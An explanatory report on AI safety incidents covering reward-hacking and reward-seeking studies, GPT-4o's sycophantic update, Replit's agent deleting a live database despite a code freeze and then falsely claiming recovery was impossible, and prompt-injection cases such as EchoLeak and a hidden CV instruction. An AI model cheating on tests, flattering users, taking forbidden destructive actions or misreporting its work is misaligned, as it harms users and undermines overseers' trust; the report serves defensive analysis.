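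These replies are more convincing about the cheating than about its consequences. Released models cheat without any such arrangement, so the cheating in the experiment is realistic. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the planted documents alone did not make their model more misaligned, but in the British replication the documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misalignment in those two models may therefore have come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it. The experiments that put the shortcuts in the instructions avoid this problem, and they produced smaller average effects.

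### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, looked at a broader habit that reinforcement learning might teach, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, such as skipping difficult tests, which a model might do out of narrow habit without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model might also behave perfectly as long as good behaviour scores well.

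That makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because a model that wants to please the grader and a model that does what its developer intends will act alike whenever the two agree. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded some behaviour *f* and the developer wanted the reverse. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were swapped. The measure is the difference in how often the copies show the behaviour:

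grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* − rate of *f* when the grader rewards the opposite

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of about zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap. The team measured the gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could not finish its task without it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 points. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, respectively, a gap of 78 points.

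The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% is not evidence that the documents made it dishonest. Documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty made it honest, but that honesty might disappear once the model concludes that nobody is grading it.

The same trend appeared more weakly in harmless choices of programming style. It also seems to be connected to reward hacking. A version of GPT-OSS that another group had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points on one style choice, compared with 33 for the original model. However, a similarly trained version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 changed far less. The effect may also depend on how a developer trains its models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project that tried to repeat the o3 finding on Olmo 3, found no such effect.

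The trend may arise because a specific trick works only in exercises with a specific flaw, whereas working out what the grader rewards works in nearly all of them. Every new kind of exercise then strengthens the general strategy, while each trick is rewarded only occasionally. *Physics of RL* describes this with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in the exercises makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

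In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues develop a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. Developers often respond to a badly learned habit by training the model on a wider range of situations, which should help against a narrow trick like AlwaysEqual but could encourage reward-seeking.

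### What could have caught it

The fault arose during post-training because a useless program could pass the tests. It appeared first as cheating on those tests and later in evaluations unrelated to programming. Nobody was harmed, because the model was experimental. If a released model had the same fault, the people at risk would include customers who received broken software and anyone affected by an agent with access to important systems.

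The cheating was a safety problem, specifically one of alignment, because the developer's scoring rewarded behaviour that the developer did not want. There was no attacker, and the model would still have learned to cheat if the training data, the weights and the computers had all been perfectly secure.

Cheating is easiest to catch in the training exercises. A developer can keep some tests hidden from the training process, check whether high-scoring programs also pass them, and have people read a sample of the programs. In the example above, reading the code would be enough to reveal the cheat. Reading the model's written reasoning can also help, but Golechha and colleagues found runs in which the model reasoned about a genuine solution and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when the training settings held the model closer to its original behaviour.

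Evaluations before release are a weaker safeguard. Golechha and colleagues found that telling a cheating model it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well, though the samples were small. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking saved versions of a model throughout training, which would let a developer see a habit forming and change the exercises before the model is finished.

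## Testing, release and retirement: GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. The company began withdrawing the update four days after the release began. The model that cheated on its programming tests never left the laboratory, but about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the first of OpenAI's two post-mortems.

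A sycophantic model seeks human approval at the expense of a good answer. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as tailoring their replies to look better to the person judging them, without making the replies any better. Compliments are the mildest form, but OpenAI wrote in its second post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

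### How approval entered the training

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on, for example, whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight engineers give each signal shapes what the model learns.

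The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user plans to quit a job and put all their savings into an untested business. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while an enthusiastic reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has weight *w* and approval has the rest, the totals are:

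frank reply = 0.8*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*)

enthusiastic reply = 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*)

The frank reply wins only if *w* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Suppose *w* starts at 70% and engineers are considering two changes that each lower it by 10 points. Either change alone leaves *w* at 60%, and the frank reply still wins, by 0.68 to 0.66. Together they lower *w* to 50%, and the enthusiastic reply wins, by 0.70 to 0.65. Engineers who tested each change only separately would therefore miss the problem.

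OpenAI gave no figures for its own signals, but it reported the same pattern, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own. The other changes included better use of fresh data and of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

### What OpenAI knew before the release

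The updated model did well on its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, programming, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations, which could block a release. These dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. They seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it.

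The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before release in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and happy trial users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

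OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, so the company had no means of checking whether a new model followed the Model Spec on this point.

### Why good results were misleading

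Tests can detect a fault only if the fault changes a score. A sycophantic model can do as well as a frank one at mathematics and programming, so exams in those subjects will not distinguish them. To measure sycophancy, a tester has to vary what the user wants to hear. For example, the tester could submit the same business plan many times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a rival's, and compare the model's ratings. A frank model would rate the plan about the same either way.

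Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs, promoting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. The experiment supports the view that a developer can make a model friendlier and less reliable without seeing much change in the usual scores, although it did not reproduce OpenAI's update.

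The A/B test had a different weakness. It measured how users reacted, but one of its measures was the thumbs-up, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good result therefore partly confirmed that the training had worked.

Users also rate a reply when they read it, before they know how following it will turn out. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls quitting their job brave and regret quitting three months later, but the rating stays in the data. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post-mortem that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

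Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Their ratings would barely affect the average, and a person in a manic state might well approve of a reply that encouraged the mania. Across all of ChatGPT's users, the same rate amounts to roughly 490,000 people a week. These figures do not show whether the chatbot contributed to any of the crises.

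### The rollback, and models that nobody can recall

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some models before release. It also said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future.

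Nearly everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI. The software developer Simon Willison found the first post-mortem thin but later compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a more critical commentary, reports that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update. If so, restoring the earlier version reduced the problem but did not remove it.

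OpenAI could reverse the update because GPT-4o is a hosted model, which runs on computers the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this. As Bengio and colleagues explain, websites that host open-weight models can delete them, which deters casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep running it or post it elsewhere. Other companies may have built products on the model and inherited its flaws, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. If OpenAI had published the weights of the April version, some people would probably still be using it.

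Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model. A developer can give access to progressively larger groups and fix problems along the way, but only until it publishes the weights.

Users who rely on a hosted model can lose it whenever the company decides to remove it. They can also lose it when a government orders its withdrawal, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026.

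### Taking the model away

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some said they needed more time to move their work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes people who had become attached to a model known for trying to please. The warmth they missed was close to the eagerness to please that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April 2025.

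On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that users could adjust the warmth of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage is a poor measure of how much people depended on the model. It represents 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and they were probably the most attached. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers, so people with free accounts could not have chosen it.

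Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects other programs to its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were making their own replacements. OpenAI had said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users who accepted these replacements may have had to adapt twice. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) records that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

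Withdrawing a model is most likely to hurt people who have become emotionally dependent on it. Bengio and colleagues describe emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. They cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. A person who talks to a chatbot every night to manage anxiety loses that support on a date the company chooses. The replacement may respond in a different manner, which can feel like the loss of a companion to someone who valued the old one. The loss could be dangerous for a person who has few other sources of support or is already in a crisis.

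This account of the harm is plausible, but the evidence so far seems to be mostly users' own stories. Bengio and colleagues report that some studies of chatbot companionship associate heavy use with greater loneliness and dependence, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect on dependence. People with existing difficulties also tend to use AI more, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

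Keeping a sycophantic model available is also risky because it may deepen the dependence that makes losing it painful. The two weeks' notice in 2026 was better than the abrupt removal in August 2025. A company could also let dependent users try the replacement alongside the old model for longer, and direct those in distress to human help. To do that, it would need to find out how many people still use the model, who they are and what they use it for.

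### Testing has become harder

The evaluation gap between test results and real use extends beyond flattery. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. They attribute the gap partly to benchmarks that don't measure what their makers intend, and partly to the variety of ways people use a general-purpose system, which is too great for any developer to test in full.

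They also warn that models can increasingly distinguish a test from real use. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this happened with GPT-4o, which apparently flattered trial users as freely as everyone else. OpenAI was not measuring the flattery. But a model that recognised a test could give frank answers to a well-designed sycophancy evaluation and then flatter people after its release.

Testers can investigate a suspicious result by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that this method is becoming less dependable. The most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's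 reasoning. Developers therefore have more reason to monitor a model's behavior after release and to keep the ability to withdraw it.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts, mainly under consumer protection law. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their central claim is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that OpenAI released one model after another without enough testing, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and make them dependent.

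The states still have to prove these allegations. They want the courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose penalties and award damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The company also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average is weak evidence about the heaviest users, who are probably at the greatest risk.

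Some of the allegations may be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

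Private plaintiffs date the fault earlier than OpenAI's post-mortems do. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most of about a dozen lawsuits claim the company released GPT-4o too early, in May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. One man alleges that he developed a delusional disorder connected with a theory of faster-than-light travel and spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. His complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), calls the sycophancy a deliberate design choice, whereas OpenAI describes the April flattery as an unintended result of training. The post-mortems give each side some support, since they describe a mistake that OpenAI corrected within days but also confirm that staff had discussed the risk and that the company had no release test for it.

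Part of the dispute is about how much harm is acceptable, which testing can't settle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted his remark at a press conference and answered, "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

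### A psychological injury without an attacker

OpenAI introduced the fault in the April update during post-training, when it combined changes that had looked harmless separately. The fault got through testing and appeared within about two days of release. No attacker was involved, and most of the people affected were using ChatGPT as OpenAI intended. This was an alignment failure, because OpenAI's training rewarded approval more than the conduct described in its own rules.

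The harm was psychological and fell on users and perhaps their families. Engineers count severe psychological injury as a safety matter, so a psychotic episode brought on by a chatbot would qualify, but excessive praise alone would not. People disagree about whether wellbeing in general belongs under "safety". Psychological harm is harder to trace to a cause than a car crash, because a delusion can develop over weeks of conversation in someone who was already unwell. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition, though some research suggests that chatbots can amplify delusions in vulnerable people.

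A test for sycophancy could have caught the fault. OpenAI might also have caught it by running a longer trial and asking people later how they felt about the advice. Expert testers noticed before the release that something was wrong, but OpenAI did not yet treat such doubts as a reason to stop a release.

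## Operation: agents that did damage with and without an attacker

An agent can do harm directly because its software lets it delete records, send messages or move money, whereas a flattering chatbot does harm through the people who follow its advice. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database with no attacker involved. A month earlier, researchers had disclosed that an outsider could use Microsoft's office assistant to extract a company's private data. In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools.

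### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows his posts about it. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with invented data and false reports, and then he found that it had deleted his live database.

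According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr reports that the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. SFist (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and had disregarded an instruction to show him all proposed changes first.

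This confession is weak evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, and panic is a common one in human writing. A full record of prompts and commands would be more useful, but The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish one.

The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data. The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. The agent may have been guessing, since SaaStr says it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin and notes that Replit's public quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Lemkin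 later told Fortune (2025) that, with what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged the agent's claims.

The agent could delete live data because it had direct access to it. According to Replit's blog, as quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. His code freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and such instructions make a model less likely to do something but cannot prevent it. A database that rejected delete commands from the agent's account would have prevented the loss even if the agent had ignored all eleven warnings.

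The model failed to follow its instructions, which is an alignment problem, and Replit had designed a system in which one such failure could destroy a customer's data. SaaStr lost time and, for a while, its records. The Stack doubts that such a new project counted as "production", the industry's word for a live system, but the design would have exposed a larger business to the same failure.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days he announced separate databases for development and live use, easier restoration, and a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that planning mode would enforce a freeze.

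According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and publishing the app applies those changes to the production database. Replit flags any change that could remove data, offers a test on a copy and waits for the user's approval. An agent's mistake can still reach customers, but only if the user approves it.

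### Prompt injection

Replit's agent did damage without an attacker, but in prompt injection an attacker writes text that an AI system later reads as data and acts on as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the applicant has changed its behaviour without having access to the system. Unlike data poisoning, prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights.

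The attack works because developers usually put their own instructions and the outside material into one prompt. The model predicts each next token from the whole prompt, and nothing in that calculation reliably separates the recruiter's request from the candidate's text.

Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command to a database. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and that developers may never eliminate prompt injection. Training a model to prioritise its developer's instructions, or marking outside text as data, only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

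He suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. On this view, a designer should assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and ask what it could then do. A fooled model that can only summarise text may give a bad summary, but one that can also send email and read the company's files could, at worst, do roughly what an attacker could do with direct access to both.

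### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers workers' questions using their emails, documents and chats. The security company Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot could then read the email while working for the employee, collect internal information and send it to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

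Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft. Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found related problems in May, so Aim did not publish its findings until 11 June, after the repair was complete. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, thought five months was very long for such a repair and attributed part of the delay to how new the problem was. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in its entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

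There is no known case of anyone using EchoLeak to steal data. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild. Outsiders have to rely on Microsoft's account. A victim would have been unlikely to notice the attack, because it could also make Copilot hide where its instructions came from.

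Willison (2025) treats EchoLeak as an instance of a pattern he had already seen in about a dozen products. A system is vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would stop the theft, but each helps make an office assistant useful.

David C describes a simple rule for deciding what to give up, which came from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot could summarise a stranger's email but not open internal files while doing so. This would have blocked EchoLeak. It would also stop Copilot from answering a customer's email with figures from an internal price list, unless an employee supplied them.

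### The Binance theft

The theft took place on 29 October 2026. Binance's preliminary report puts the affected assets at about $6.34 billion, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026). News coverage of the report describes these steps:

1. Attackers invented a recruitment process, and a Binance engineer downloaded a malicious program disguised as a technical test.
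2. They also used a tampered developer tool, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, lists separately from the interview.
3. Over several months they moved between developers' computers.
4. They misused one of Binance's internal AI tools to extend their access.
5. They reached a service that authorises transactions from Binance's wallets, and withdrew money for nearly four hours.

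Accounts differ on what the AI tool contributed. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) says it helped the attackers reach the computers of engineers who worked on the wallets. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) says they used it to reach the wallet systems. Either way, the fake interview, the tampered tool and the withdrawals were separate steps, and attackers used fake job offers and malicious downloads long before there were language models to exploit.

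Commentators disagree about how much AI mattered. The day after the theft, before Binance had described the attack in detail, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted the commentator Eric Schiffer, who took it as the start of a wave of AI hacking. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert instead pointed to the company's own AI tools, which became part of the hack, and to the risks of fake interviews and poor AI security at work. In the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blamed the way Binance's staff used AI.

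The reported sequence supports treating the AI tool as one part of the attack. Makhana Mornings notes that the report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The headline about vibe coding goes too far by treating one step as the cause of the entire theft. Removing the tool's access would have prevented the theft if the tool was the attackers' only route to the wallets, but if it was just a faster route, attackers who had spent months on engineers' computers would probably have found another.

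Binance has rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026). By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, roughly 45% of the total, though frozen money still has to be recovered. Binance also said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, which suggests that the company has borne most of the loss so far.

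### Measures that help against accidents and attacks

Four ordinary precautions would have helped in most of these cases. The table describes what each might have done.

| Precaution | Replit | EchoLeak | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent could not have deleted live data | An outsider's email could not have led Copilot to internal files | The AI tool and developers' computers would have given less access to the wallets |
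| Separate test and live systems | The agent would have damaged only test data | Little help, since Copilot needs real email to be useful | The fake technical test could have run on an isolated machine |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Lemkin could have refused the deletion | The employee could have stopped data from leaving | A second person on a secure device could have refused the withdrawals |
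| Logging | A record of commands would have shown what the agent had done | Failed attempts might have revealed an attacker | Unusual access might have raised an alarm during the months of preparation |

Limited permissions are probably the most dependable of the four, because they stop a harmful command whatever its cause, whether the agent has misread an empty query or is following a hidden instruction.

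Confirmation protects less well against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can make a harmful request look routine or approve it from a computer they already control. A person who has to approve fifty harmless actions a day may also stop reading the requests, which weakens protection against accidents too. Confirmation is therefore most useful for a few actions that nobody can undo, and the request should go to a separate device and state exactly what will happen.

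Limiting the size of actions can help when confirmation fails. The Binance withdrawals averaged about $1.6 billion an hour. If the wallets had enforced a limit of, say, $100 million an hour, the thieves could have taken at most $400 million in the same time. A similar limit could stop a faulty agent from deleting more than a few records before somebody checks.

Logging also creates a security risk. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. For an assistant like Copilot, such a log would contain private emails and documents, so the log itself would be worth stealing.

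Some measures help mainly against accidents. Giving Replit's agent accurate documentation makes a false statement about backups less likely, but does nothing to stop an attacker. Planning mode lets a user discuss an idea safely, but an intruder who controls the account can switch it off. Backups restore data whether it was deleted by accident or by an attacker, but they cannot make a leaked email secret again or return stolen cryptocurrency. They also have to be out of the agent's reach. lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a later accident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its volume-level backups with a single command, in nine seconds.

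Other measures are useful only against attackers. Filters for injected instructions would not have helped Lemkin, whose agent received none. Withdrawing stolen credentials would not have helped either, because the agent was using access that Replit had deliberately given it. David C warns against relying on a list of forbidden phrases even to stop attackers, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

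### Why other industries analyse the two together

In a chemical plant, a pressure valve may fail to open because it has rusted or because an intruder has changed its settings, and either failure can cause the same explosion. IEC TR 63069, a technical report first published in 2019, therefore explains to makers of industrial control systems how to apply the safety standard IEC 61508 alongside IEC 62443, a series of security standards for these systems. Security measures should protect the plant's safety functions, and safety and security measures should not undermine each other. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but on an emergency control panel it could keep out an operator typing in a hurry.

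William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a more thorough way to combine safety and security in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014). Analysts first identify the losses that an organisation cannot accept, before listing possible faults or attackers. They then identify the conditions under which those losses could occur and the commands that could bring those conditions about. After that, they ask why someone or something might issue such a command.

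In the Replit case, the unacceptable loss would be the permanent destruction of customers' records. The dangerous condition is that an agent can erase live data and its backups without a person's approval. The command might come from a model that misreads an empty query, from a hidden instruction in a document or from an intruder with a stolen password. The analysts can forbid agents from erasing live data on their own before they know which of these is most likely. A team that started from a list of known attacks could have missed this rule, because the Replit incident involved no attack.

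The method also directs attention to the whole system. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws on Leveson's view that safety belongs to a system and never to a single component. In EchoLeak, for example, the danger came from combining functions that are each reasonable for an office assistant: reading email, searching internal files, and including links or images in an answer.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They observe that the two fields grew up separately and define even their basic terms inconsistently, although attacks on models trained to be safe repeatedly show that the fields are closely connected. They propose a common framework to help each field take account of the other. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show how much harm joint analysis would prevent. The three incidents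 give it some support, since limited permissions would have helped in all of them.

### Why attacks still need separate treatment

An attacker adapts, so failure rates measured in ordinary use do not predict attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an email assistant mistakenly obeys text in one of every million ordinary emails. A company that receives 10,000 emails a day can expect one such failure about every 100 days. An attacker does not send ordinary emails. If one in 1,000 hostile wordings works, and the attacker tries *n* different ones independently, the chance of finding at least one that works is:

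P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 95% after 3,000. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording against every company with the same assistant, and it may work almost every time until the developer fixes the flaw.

Attackers also make the usual calculation for layers of protection unreliable. If two filters each miss one harmful message in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But an attacker searches for messages that get past both, and if the developer trained the filters on similar examples, the same wording may defeat them together. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft had tried to block this kind of attack at several points in Copilot, and the researchers still found a way through.

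According to Singhal, safety engineers can stop once the remaining risk is low enough for society to tolerate, although they have to reassess it when conditions change. Defenders facing an adaptive opponent have to keep working, because a defence that holds this year may fail once someone finds a new method. But David C expects that most attackers will need several attempts to refine an injection, so a company that investigates failed commands may catch them early.

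A company also needs different rules for when to tell the public about accidents and attacks, even if one team investigates both. Lemkin described his problems with Replit as they happened, which warned other customers and put pressure on the company to respond within days. Aim Security kept EchoLeak secret for five months because publishing the flaw before Microsoft had fixed it would have shown attackers how to use it.

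## An unfair outcome without an accident or an attack: Amsterdam's welfare model

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed and tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city worked hard to make the model fair, but in live use it wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than foreign ones. Nobody had attacked the model, and there had been no accident like the deletion of Lemkin's database.

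Most of what outsiders know comes from a June 2025 investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports published the technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The tests did not reproduce every earlier result exactly, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

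### Why the city wanted a model

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

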